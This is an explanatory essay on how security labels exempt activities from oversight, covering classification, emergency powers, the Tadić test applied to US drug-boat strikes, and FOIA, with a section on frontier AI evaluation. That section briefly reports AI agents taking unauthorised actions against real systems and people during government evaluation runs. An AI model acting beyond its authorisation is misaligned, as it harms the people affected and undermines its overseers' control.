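# Whether security and counter-terrorism labels can exempt activities, including advanced AI development, from ordinary oversight and disclosure

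## What a security label changes in law

Many laws apply different rules to an activity once someone with the power to do so describes it as national security, defence, counter-terrorism or armed conflict. Such a description, or security label, can bring an exemption, a legal provision that removes an activity, a body or a piece of information from a duty that would otherwise apply. Most of these duties are part of ordinary oversight, meaning the evaluation, reporting, disclosure, licensing and court review that apply without a security label.

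Suppose a ministry wants to build a fuel depot beside a river. If the depot will supply buses, planning law requires the ministry to study the risk of a leak, publish the study, hold a hearing and defend its permit in court if the neighbours sue. But if the ministry calls the same depot a defence installation, and the planning statute exempts defence installations, planning law no longer requires anyone to study the risk or tell the neighbours about it, even though a leak would do the same harm. The ministry may have a good reason for seeking the exemption, since a published plan of the valves would help a saboteur. That reason justifies withholding the plan, but it is much less obvious that it justifies exempting the leak study.

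### Four ways a label works

The depot fell under an exclusion, a clause that takes a class of activity outside a statute. The legislature writes the clause, but the body that carries out the activity is usually the first to apply it, by deciding that its own work is excluded. None of the statute then applies, including any complaint or inspection procedure it set up.

The wording of an exclusion decides how far it reaches. The EU's old data protection directive of 1995 excluded data processing that concerned public security, defence or state security, whoever carried it out, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment. The Court read a later directive on electronic communications differently. Several member states argued that this directive could not apply to their surveillance laws because those laws served national security. According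 to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring …* (2020), the directive does apply where a national law requires phone and internet companies to store records or hand them over. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) reports that the EU AI Act returns to the broader model, with a national security exclusion that applies regardless of the actor.

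A label can also make information secret. Classification is a formal government decision to keep information secret because its release would damage national security. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) reserves the original decision to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials who hold the authority by designation or written delegation. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is marked Confidential if the expected harm is damage, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage.

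The legal effect of classification is to block disclosure. An agency may classify a record after somebody has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, provided that a senior official personally takes part in the decision or directs it. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and requires them to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Outsiders can do little with the rule on doubt, because the order expressly states that the rule creates no right a court could review. Staff who lawfully hold the information may challenge its status inside the government. People who copy or summarise a classified document carry over its marking and need no classification authority to do so, so the person who marks a page may never have judged what damage disclosure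 would cause.

A formal declaration can activate emergency and wartime powers. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* distinguishes powers that are always available to the President from standby powers, which Congress has granted in advance but the President can use only after formally declaring a national emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when the President declares an emergency, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to obtain money for a border wall that Congress had expressly denied him. The declaration let him use a military construction statute to help build the wall without Congress's ordinary control over that spending.

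Presidents sometimes claim emergency powers that no statute grants. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) says that the US Constitution contains no express emergency powers for the President, and that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether inherent ones exist. It also says the Court has made clear that Congress may constrain the President's constitutional authorities when it acts within its own powers. A power claimed under a statute is easier to check than one claimed as inherent in the presidency, because a reader can look up the statute's conditions.

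Finally, an official can attach the label to a named person, company or product. The US Secretary of State, for example, designates foreign terrorist organisations, and anyone who then knowingly gives such a group material support commits a federal crime. The designated party tends to lose freedoms, such as the freedom to trade or hold a bank account, while the government may no longer have to disclose its evidence publicly. Officials can also designate technology. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains that an executive order of June 2026 lets the Director of the National Security Agency decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models".

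### Exempting an activity and exempting information about it

The depot shows the difference between these two exemptions, which people often confuse. Under the planning exclusion, the ministry need not study the leak at all. If it had relied on classification instead, it would still have had to do the study, and the neighbours would have lost only their right to read it. An inspector with a security clearance could then check the work, and a later government could release it. When the activity itself is exempt, there may be nothing to inspect or release.

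A neighbour who asks for the leak study gets the same refusal whether the study is secret or was never written. So a reviewer should find out early whether it exists.

Exempting an activity from a law does not make it secret. If a depot is exempt from planning law, people may still be able to obtain the ministry's records of it through a freedom of information request. Keeping a document secret also does not exempt the conduct it describes from the law. The conditions in the White House order all concern information, and none of them releases an agency from a statute that governs what it does.

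The order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so a private AI developer cannot classify the test results of its own commercial model. A government contractor that believes something it has produced should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A developer that withholds results "for national security" without such a decision is either relying on another rule, perhaps one on trade secrets, or has no rule to rely on.

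### National security, public security and policing

EU law separates national security from police work, although the everyday meaning of "national security" includes a good deal of policing. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, while public security and the fight against crime fall within EU law. A government therefore has more freedom to act if it can reclassify a public security or crime-fighting measure as a national security one.

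EU law gives states more power over phone records when they are protecting national security than when they are fighting crime. In a case that arose from an Irish criminal investigation, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) ruled that a state may not require phone companies to keep records of everyone's calls and locations to fight serious crime. It may require the same companies to keep the same records on the same customers to protect national security, if three conditions are met. The state must face a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the order, and the order must run for a limited time, which the state may extend while the threat persists.

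At the hearing, the European Commission tried to soften this by suggesting that particularly serious crime could count as a threat to national security. The Court disagreed, reasoning that crime is a general and permanent risk, whereas a threat to national security requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances". It added that the lawful storage of records for national security has no bearing on whether a state may store them to fight crime, so a security label covers only the purpose for which the state obtained it.

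Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou doubt that national security can be kept separate from public security. The Court's descriptions of public security mention the survival of the population and risks to military interests, which sound like national security, and terrorism appears under both headings. They argue that the only difference left is one of timing, between a foreseeable threat and a general one, and that intelligence services and police forces working together on the same plot will find it hard to apply. They are right that the definitions overlap, but the requirement to show concrete circumstances still lets a reviewer ask what happened, when, and why the threat persists. The Court's definition of national security also matters outside surveillance. *Safeguarding ‘national security’ in a public procurement context* (2025) notes that the Court has since referred to it in a dispute over public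 contracts.

### What evaluation and disclosure mean for a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Legislators need a more precise definition, so California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computational operations used in training (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

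Evaluation means testing such a model for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour. Testers may have it try to break into a practice network, question it about biological weapons, or watch whether it evades their limits. A pre-release evaluation takes place before anyone outside the developer can use the model. The tests themselves can go wrong. In accounts published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people.

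Disclosure means telling somebody outside the company what the developer knows, by publishing a risk assessment, reporting a serious incident to an authority, or giving a government tester the results. A developer has good reason not to publish a step-by-step account of how a model broke into a network, because it could help an attacker, but that risk does little to justify withholding the account from a regulator who can store it safely.

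An exemption also only matters where there is a duty, and developers of frontier models have fewer duties than the volume of policy documents suggests. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so in most of these places a developer does not need a security label to avoid testing.

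Where duties do exist, dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or security uses, makes it hard to say which activities a label covers. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) traces the June order to new models, in particular Claude Mythos Preview from the US company Anthropic, that far outpaced humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same skill can help a bank's engineers repair their own systems or an intelligence service break into someone else's.

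At a depot that serves both army lorries and buses, an inspector could use the customer list to count each. An AI model is harder to divide this way because it acquires its capabilities in training and passes them to every product built on it. Schwab and colleagues point out that no single application reveals all of those capabilities. The training may also serve both commerce and defence. A security label attached to the training would therefore also shelter the chatbot that the public uses, while a label attached only to a military customer's use would leave the training under ordinary rules.

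### Securitisation: how a threat justifies an exception

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of why such labels persuade people. In its theory of securitisation, someone with authority, usually a government, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something its audience values, such as the state. If the audience agrees, the issue moves out of normal politics, and measures that the audience would previously have rejected become acceptable. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, put more weight on the forms, databases and office routines through which officials treat a matter as a security issue without anyone publicly declaring a threat. For example, officials may carry a secrecy marking from one document to the next.

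Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds a similar pattern in AI policy, where governments and companies cite the race between the United States and China as a reason to drop safety rules. He objects that a lead won this way does not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But someone who believes in the race could treat the same narrow gap as a reason to move faster. Securitisation theory does not settle the dispute, since it explains how a claim of danger wins acceptance, whether or not the danger is real. Talk of a race also does not exempt anyone until a legislature or an official gives it legal force.

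### Questions to ask of a claimed exemption

The order of these questions saves work, because a claim that fails an early one may need no further study.

1. What power does the claim rest on? The answer should name a statute, an order or a treaty article, and the official who used it. A minister's speech is not a power, and neither is a company's statement that its work is sensitive.

2. Which duty does that power remove? A clause in planning law does nothing to the law on water pollution. This is also the point at which to establish whether the exemption covers the depot or only the documents about it.

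3. Do the facts fit the label? For the depot, that means finding out who will draw the fuel. For an emergency measure, it means asking what the threat is and whether it has passed.

4. Who can review the decision, and can they overturn it? In the Irish phone records case, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded, a chief superintendent inside the police force decided whether the police's own requests for data were necessary, though a designated judge could later call that officer to account. For national security storage orders, the Court requires review by a court or an independent body whose decision binds the government.

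5. What replaces the lost oversight? Substitute oversight is the closed or internal review that applies in place of the ordinary kind, for instance by an intelligence committee or an inspector general. It should do the job that the missing duty did. At the depot, someone with a clearance would have to read the leak study and have the authority to keep the tanks empty.

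## Counter-terrorism and armed conflict: checking that the facts fit the label

When the US Coast Guard suspects a speedboat of carrying cocaine, it normally orders the boat to stop. If the boat keeps going, the crew fires warning shots, then shoots out the engines, boards the boat and arrests the people on it. Police work under a similar limit. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms allow an officer to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

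Soldiers in an armed conflict work under international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. They may attack an enemy fighter for his status alone, even if he is asleep or retreating and threatens nobody at that moment. Civilians, prisoners, the wounded and the shipwrecked remain protected. But anyone the government counts as a fighter can be killed without the arrest, evidence and trial that policing rules would have required. Mislabelling someone can therefore lead to his death, which no later review can undo.

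A government that wants to target a terrorist group's members as fighters has to claim that it is in an armed conflict with the group, because a terrorism label alone does not permit this. For example, the statute under which the US Secretary of State designates foreign terrorist organisations does not authorise anyone to kill their members.

### The Tadić test

The standard test for an armed conflict comes from the prosecution of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes against civilians in the Prijedor region of Bosnia in 1992. Tadić denied that there was an armed conflict in Prijedor, because Bosnian Serbs had taken it over politically and without combat, and argued that the law of war therefore did not apply there. In October 1995 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, rejected his argument. They held that an armed conflict exists when states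 use force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organised armed group, or between two such groups inside one country. The wider fighting in Bosnia easily met that standard, and the alleged crimes were closely related to it, so it did not matter whether anyone had fought in Prijedor itself.

Lawyers call fighting between a state and an armed group a non-international armed conflict, even if it crosses borders, when the group is organised and the violence is intense. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists evidence for both conditions in *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024). An organised group may have a command structure, a headquarters, territory, a supply of weapons and recruits, and the ability to plan operations or negotiate a ceasefire. To judge intensity, a reviewer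 looks at the number and length of the clashes, the weapons used, the casualties, the destruction and the number of civilians who have fled. No single item is essential. There is no minimum duration, but the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would be enough.

A government's announcement does not settle whether an armed conflict exists. The states that drafted the Geneva Conventions of 1949 chose the term "armed conflict" over "war" partly because a state can always claim that its attack is only a police action. They were worried about governments that deny a war to escape its rules, but the same factual test applies to a government that declares one to escape the rules of policing. RULAC's *Contemporary challenges for classification* explains that descriptive categories have no legal significance of their own, so giving the conflict a new name does not help the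 government either.

The ICRC acknowledges that the test has a weakness, because no central authority classifies conflicts and each party has to decide for itself which law governs its operations. The ICRC also treats motive as irrelevant. A gang that fights for money can be a party to an armed conflict if it is organised and the fighting is intense, so calling drug cartels "mere criminals" does not rebut the US government's case for attacking them.

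### The US strikes on alleged drug boats

On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups his administration had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The first strike came on 2 September in the Caribbean, and the campaign later spread to the eastern Pacific. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice, issued its memo on the strikes on 5 September, three days after they began. This chronology comes from *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge in New York hearing a lawsuit over the memo's release.

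In October 2025 the administration notified Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict. According to the government's wording, quoted in the American Civil Liberties Union's *FOIA Request* (2025), the President had determined that the designated cartels were "non-state armed groups", that their actions amounted to an armed attack on the United States, and that their affiliates were "unlawful combatants". The Intercept (2025) reports that the memo also declares the personnel involved in the strikes immune from prosecution. A Justice Department spokesperson told the outlet that the strikes complied with the laws of armed conflict, so the orders were lawful and those who followed them were protected. That defence depends on an armed conflict actually existing.

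The administration argues on policy grounds that the drug trade kills Americans on the scale of a war and that the strikes reduce the supply. Applying the Tadić test to this argument takes several steps.

Intensity is normally measured between a state and one particular group. After most of the early strikes, according to The Intercept, Trump or Hegseth said only that the dead belonged to an unspecified designated organisation. The memo has a list of such organisations attached, but being listed together does not make them a single party to a conflict. The ICRC would add together the violence of several groups only if they coordinate closely, for example by running joint operations or timing their attacks together, and it says that a common enemy is not enough. The government has published nothing to show that the listed groups coordinate against the United States, and some of them fight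 each other.

**Is the party organised?** Mexico's largest cartels might well qualify, because they have commanders, military weapons and control over some territory. Tren de Aragua, the Venezuelan gang that Trump blamed for the first boat, is a weaker candidate. In April 2025 the US National Intelligence Council described it as decentralised and made up of small cells.

**Is the violence intense enough?** Before September 2025 none of the listed groups had fought a sustained campaign against US forces. In *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea*, Saul (2026), the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, rejects both the self-defence and the law-of-war justifications and calls the attacks serial extrajudicial killings. He also rejects the overdose argument, saying that deaths from illicit drugs "are not assimilable to an armed attack" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Trump 'Murder'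 Spree at Sea May Constitute 'Crimes Against Humanity'*). Drug deaths are a grave harm, but they follow from sales to willing buyers, and the indicators of intensity concern fighting. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, objects in a CNN report carried by KION that the same logic would let the administration use lethal force against a drug-trafficking group of any size.

The government has a better argument about the later strikes. The ICRC counts one-sided attacks towards intensity if the side under attack is organised. After more than a year of bombing, the United States could say that an armed conflict exists now even if none existed at the start. This argument might work for a single organised group that had suffered many of the strikes. But it cannot justify the first strike, and accepting it would reward a government for killing enough people to create its own legal basis. It also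 would not settle whether the United States may use force at all, since the ICRC stresses that classifying a situation as an armed conflict never makes the resort to force lawful.

**Could the United States have joined an existing conflict?** Raw Story's *‘Significant problem’*, relaying the Guardian, reports that the classified memo presents the strikes as collective self-defence of allies such as Mexico and Colombia. On this theory, the cartels fund armed violence against those governments with drug money, so destroying the cargo weakens the cartels. This is the most promising version of the claim, because Mexico and Colombia have both seen years of heavy fighting with armed groups. Under the ICRC's approach, a state becomes a party to an existing conflict if it takes part in the hostilities where that conflict is under way and pools its military resources with one of the sides. Only actions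 that directly affect the enemy's ability to fight count. Sinking one cocaine shipment on the high seas is far removed from a battle in Colombia. Collective self-defence also requires the attacked state to ask for help, as the International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, and Colombia's president at the time, Gustavo Petro, publicly called the strikes murder.

Even in a real armed conflict, not every smuggler would be a lawful target. Civilians lose protection only while directly taking part in hostilities. In a separate memo on the operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote, referring to the boat strikes, that direct participation includes "assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security, a legal analysis site, objects that the memo cites no authority for that statement. If earning money for an armed group counted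 as direct participation, a farmer who sold the group food could be a target too.

The law of war also restricts the strikes themselves. In September 2025, two survivors of the first attack were trying to climb back onto the boat when the military struck it again, according to a source in CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress replied that the two might still have been in the fight. The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so the second strike needs its own justification even if the government is right about everything else.

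On the public evidence, the first strikes do not meet the Tadić test. Classified intelligence might strengthen the case that the groups were organised enough, or show closer links between particular boats and a war elsewhere. It seems less likely to reveal protracted fighting with the United States, which would probably already be public knowledge.

### The 60-day limit

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies when a president sends US forces into hostilities without approval from Congress. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the period. Trump reported the first boat strike on 4 September 2025, so the 60 days ran out in early November. The Washington Post reported that shortly before then, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the limit did not apply.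 He said the strikes were not "hostilities" because the military carried them out largely with drones and the boat crews could not hit back at Americans.

The Obama administration made a similar argument in 2011 to justify continuing its air campaign in Libya past the deadline. The argument has a basis in the text, since the resolution does not define "hostilities." "Armed conflict" and "hostilities" come from different bodies of law, so a lawyer can accept one and deny the other without formally contradicting himself.

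The administration's factual claims are harder to reconcile. It justifies the killings by saying that the cartels are waging an armed attack serious enough to trigger the law of war, but to avoid the deadline it says that the people it is fighting cannot endanger a single American serviceman. The drafting history also counts against its position. According to the House committee's 1973 report, the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered "hostilities" the broader term, so an armed conflict without hostilities is close to the opposite of what they had in mind.

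Congress has not enforced the limit against the boat campaign. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes.

### The toll and the state of the lawsuits

By the strike of 30 November 2026, the campaign had killed at least 246 people, according to CBS News. Outlook India's *US Strikes On Drug Boats Could Be Crimes Against Humanity* reports an official count for a shorter period, April to June 2026, of 19 vessels and about 56 people killed or presumed dead. The military usually says that intelligence confirmed a boat's role in trafficking, but it published no such evidence for the November strike. Senator Tim Kaine told a hearing in June that the targeting criteria had never included evidence of drugs on board, Common Dreams reports. In September, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to seek the approval of allies in the region but said the United States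 would still destroy boats if necessary.

Saul considers the attacks plausibly crimes against humanity. *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Saul wants the United States to prosecute those responsible. His findings do not bind any court. Two lawsuits directly concern the killings, one brought by Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike and one by the families of two Trinidadian men killed in a strike.

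The legal memo has remained secret, although members of Congress have had access to it and some have criticised its reasoning. On 30 September 2026 Judge Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted the memo as its "working law", the rules it applies, and so could not withhold it as advice. He did not decide whether a separate privilege for communications with the President protects it. To settle that, he ordered the government to tell him privately who had read the memo and why, and on 27 October he refused to withdraw the order. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that he was still weighing the question in early December. By contrast, Just Security notes that the administration released its Venezuela memo almost immediately.

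### Labels that courts cut back

Judges often defer to governments on security, and state secrets claims can end a case before the facts come out, so rulings that limit the use of a security label are fairly rare. In three of the best known, the courts examined what the government had done in response to the threat, without challenging most of its account of the threat itself.

The United States had a stronger claim to an armed conflict with al-Qaeda than it has with the cartels. Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and Congress authorised military force within days. President George W. Bush then ordered military commissions, which are courts run by the armed forces, to try foreign terrorism suspects. Their rules allowed officials to exclude a defendant from parts of his trial and convict him on evidence he had never seen. Bush also decided that Common Article 3 of the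 Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for conflicts that are not between states, did not protect al-Qaeda members because the conflict with them was international in scope. The government therefore treated the detainees as enemies in a war but denied them both the ordinary rights of criminal defendants and the basic protections of the law of war.

Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo Bay who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, challenged his trial by military commission. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to three. It held that the commissions broke both the US military code and Common Article 3, which requires trial by a regularly constituted court with recognised judicial guarantees. The Court read "not of an international character" to cover any conflict that is not between nations, which closed the gap Bush had relied on. The ruling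 restored minimum standards for a trial and required the President to get authority from Congress to depart from the military code. It did not release Hamdan or question the government's power to hold him while the fighting lasted. Congress authorised new commissions within four months, and one of them convicted him in 2008, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2012.

After the September 11 attacks, the British Parliament allowed the Home Secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if he could not deport them, usually because they faced torture at home. The European Convention on Human Rights protects liberty, but in a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend that protection as far as the situation strictly requires. The government declared such an emergency to justify the detentions and held several of the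 men in Belmarsh prison in London. The detainees could appeal to a special tribunal, which heard the secret evidence in their absence.

In *A v Home Secretary* (2004) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled against the government by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, and only Lord Hoffmann firmly denied it. But the power to detain foreign suspects did not fit the threat that the government described. British citizens with links to al-Qaeda were dangerous too, yet the government could not detain them under this power. A foreign suspect could go free if he agreed to leave the country, and could then continue plotting abroad. The Lords quashed the order suspending the right to liberty and declared the detention power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a declaration does not strike down an Act of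 Parliament, so the men stayed in detention until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the power with control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of both British and foreign suspects.

The Kadi cases arose after a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence or a hearing. The EU's lower court thought it could barely review the freeze, because the EU was carrying out a Security Council decision. In 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that EU measures must respect fundamental rights whatever their origin, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

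The European Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again, so the Court's second judgment, in 2013, was about the facts. It held that EU judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that the authorities must supply the supporting material if the listed person contests the reasons. None of the allegations against Kadi met that standard. By then the UN had removed him from its list, after he had spent more than a decade under sanctions.

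### When the policing label gives more freedom

Calling an operation a war can reduce a government's freedom to act, though the boat strikes might suggest otherwise. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, forbids states to use riot-control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", but permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, if the types and quantities suit that purpose. Soldiers therefore may not drive enemy fighters out of a trench with the same tear gas that police may use on a crowd. Part of the reason for the ban is that troops under attack cannot tell tear gas from a lethal gas, and may retaliate with something worse.

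In October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow it up. On the third day Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the hall and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most from the effects of the gas. Russian officials said it was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but never disclosed the formula.

This gas was probably not a riot-control agent. The Convention defines such an agent as one whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends, and an opioid can stop a person breathing. Russia could still rely on the wider permission for law enforcement, a term the Convention does not define. The label was also open to dispute, because Russian forces were fighting an organised armed group in Chechnya, although Moscow called the campaign a counter-terrorist operation. Under Tadić, the law of war can apply to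 acts far from the battlefield if they are closely related to the fighting, and the militants had demanded that Russia withdraw from Chechnya. If the siege was part of that conflict, the law-enforcement exception is much harder to invoke.

Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the Court applied the right to life and did not decide what the Convention permitted. It accepted the decision to use the gas because there was a danger of an explosion and the gas gave most hostages a chance to survive. But it found that Russia had violated the right to life in the rescue that followed. The authorities had started the evacuation late, shared too little information with the medical teams and provided too few medics at the scene. They had also failed to investigate the rescue effectively. So although the Court accepted that the emergency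 was real, the government still had a duty to plan the hostages' rescue.

The meaning of the law-enforcement clause remained unsettled for almost two decades after the siege. In 2021 the Convention's member states decided by 85 votes to 10, with Russia opposed, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

### Signs that a label outruns its facts

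One sign that a label doesn't fit the facts is that the government changes it depending on the rule at stake. A reviewer should check what the government has told other audiences about the same operation, such as a legislature that controls its war powers or a court hearing a detainee's case. If the government calls the operation a war in one document and something less in another, at least one of the documents probably misdescribes the facts.

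In October 2025 two men survived a US strike on a semi-submersible vessel in the Caribbean. An army would normally hold captured enemy fighters, and a police force would charge captured smugglers. The United States did neither and sent the men home to Ecuador and Colombia. Ecuador released its citizen because it had no evidence of a crime. Detaining the men would have let a court consider whether there was a war.

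The timing of a written legal opinion matters but can mislead, because an opinion that appears after the first use of force may only record advice that lawyers gave orally beforehand. It is more telling if the situation did not change when the new rules replaced the old ones. Smugglers were running cocaine through the Caribbean in August 2025 much as they did in September, and the Coast Guard was still arresting them.

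A reviewer can also ask what evidence would make the government withdraw the label. For an armed conflict, this might be evidence that the group has broken up or the fighting has stopped. An official who cannot answer is probably describing a policy, which can continue indefinitely, rather than a conflict.

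## Secrecy: what a security label lets governments and companies withhold

Checking the facts behind a security label requires records, which the government usually holds. In the United States, people mainly request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Act applies only to agencies, so it does not require private AI developers to disclose anything to the public. If a developer gives test results to an agency in confidence, the agency may be able to withhold them under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information even without a security label.

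### How a request for US records proceeds

In 2023, leaders of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, announced that it had finished an AI roadmap and a 60-day study of generative AI. Inspectors general had completed a report on the agency's use of AI in 2022. None of these documents was public in March 2024, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested them. According to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the NSA acknowledged the request, refused to expedite it and had released nothing when the group sued seven weeks later.

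The law gives an agency 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances. An agency that misses the deadline faces little penalty, because the requester only gains the right to sue without finishing the agency's internal appeals. According to Pentagon data cited by Common Dreams, the Pentagon took over 30 percent longer on average to answer complex requests in 2025 than in 2024, and granted only 17 percent of requests in full.

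An agency that refuses to release records on security grounds will usually cite Exemption 1, which covers information that an executive order allows the government to keep secret in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, provided that officials have properly classified it under that order. The order in force is still Executive Order 13526 of 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, identifies it as the governing order on its *ISOO Reports* page and in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). A president can replace the order with a new one, so a reviewer should check which order applied when officials made the decision.

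The agency has to explain what harm disclosure would do. The law firm Husch Blackwell sought the Commerce Department's final proposals for adding foreign companies to its export-restriction list. In April 2026, the court ruled for the department on a renewed motion, after further briefing. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the ruling as finding that the department had identified specific harms, such as exposing the targets of foreign intelligence collection.

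Exemption 3 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers records that another statute protects, and the agency may not need to show that they are classified. A 1959 law, for instance, protects information about the NSA's organisation and activities, and courts do not require the agency to prove that disclosure would cause harm. A requester therefore has to argue that the statute doesn't cover the records. In the mid-2000s the National Reconnaissance Office, which develops spy satellites, refused to release unclassified parts of its budget request, citing a statute that exempted its "operational files". The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, argued that the papers had circulated outside those files. A judge agreed in 2006 and ordered the office to process the request.

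Sometimes an agency will neither confirm nor deny that it has any records, which is known as a Glomar response. In 2020 a privacy group asked six agencies for records about surveillance involving 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. It wanted to know whether agencies had collected the members' communications from the internet's main cables, or had asked to see the members' names where intelligence reports had concealed them. All six gave a Glomar response, and a federal appeals court upheld those responses in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (Millett, 2025).

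The agencies had a good argument. Suppose the NSA truthfully tells a requester that it has no records on A and B, but declines to answer about C. The requester can infer that C has been a target or has been in contact with one, and a foreign spy learns that it is safe to talk to A and B. To protect C, the NSA has to decline to answer about everyone, including people it has no records on.

The agencies did not have to search their files, because the answer does not depend on what is in them. The privacy group objected that its request might cover harmless policy papers, such as a guide to handling the names of members of Congress, but the court still accepted a blanket refusal. A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already officially acknowledged the records. The NSA would therefore have struggled to use one for the AI roadmap its director had described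 in public.

Once an agency admits that it has records and the requester sues, the agency normally has to justify each withholding. It lists the documents and the exemption claimed for each in a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 appeals court case. Without the index, the requester would have to argue about documents he has never seen. The agency must also release any harmless passages it can reasonably separate from the rest.

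### Why judges may read the documents

In 1971 Representative Patsy Mink of Hawaii and 32 other members of Congress sued for government reports on an underground nuclear test planned for Amchitka Island in Alaska. Some of the papers dealt with the test's environmental effects. The government said in an affidavit that officials had classified the most important papers.

In *EPA v. Mink* (1973) the Supreme Court held that a document's classification was enough to withhold it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's exemption then covered anything that an executive order required to be kept secret, and judges could not inspect classified papers to check whether the classification was justified or to separate out the harmless parts. An official could therefore defeat a request by classifying a document, even if it should not have been classified.

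In 1974, Congress limited Exemption 1 to information that is "in fact properly classified" and expressly allowed judges to examine records in private and decide afresh whether the government could withhold them. President Gerald Ford vetoed the bill, partly because he thought judges lacked the expertise to overrule officials on military and intelligence secrets, but Congress overrode the veto.

The amendment allows judges to read the documents but does not require it, and many decide on the agency's affidavit alone. Millett explains that courts uphold a refusal if the agency's explanation is reasonably detailed and "logical or plausible", and if nothing in the record seriously contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Judges also defer to officials' predictions of harm. Ford's worry about judges' expertise is a fair reason for some deference on questions such as whether a document would expose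 a spy. It is a weaker reason for not reading the document, since a judge needs no intelligence training to notice that a paragraph only repeats a public speech.

### Keeping unclassified records from the public

Much sensitive government information is unclassified, but officials may still mark it "controlled unclassified information", a category that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes as vague and very broad. The category covers any unclassified record that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect with special controls. Its dozens of subjects include water assessments and agencies' replies to congressional oversight inquiries.

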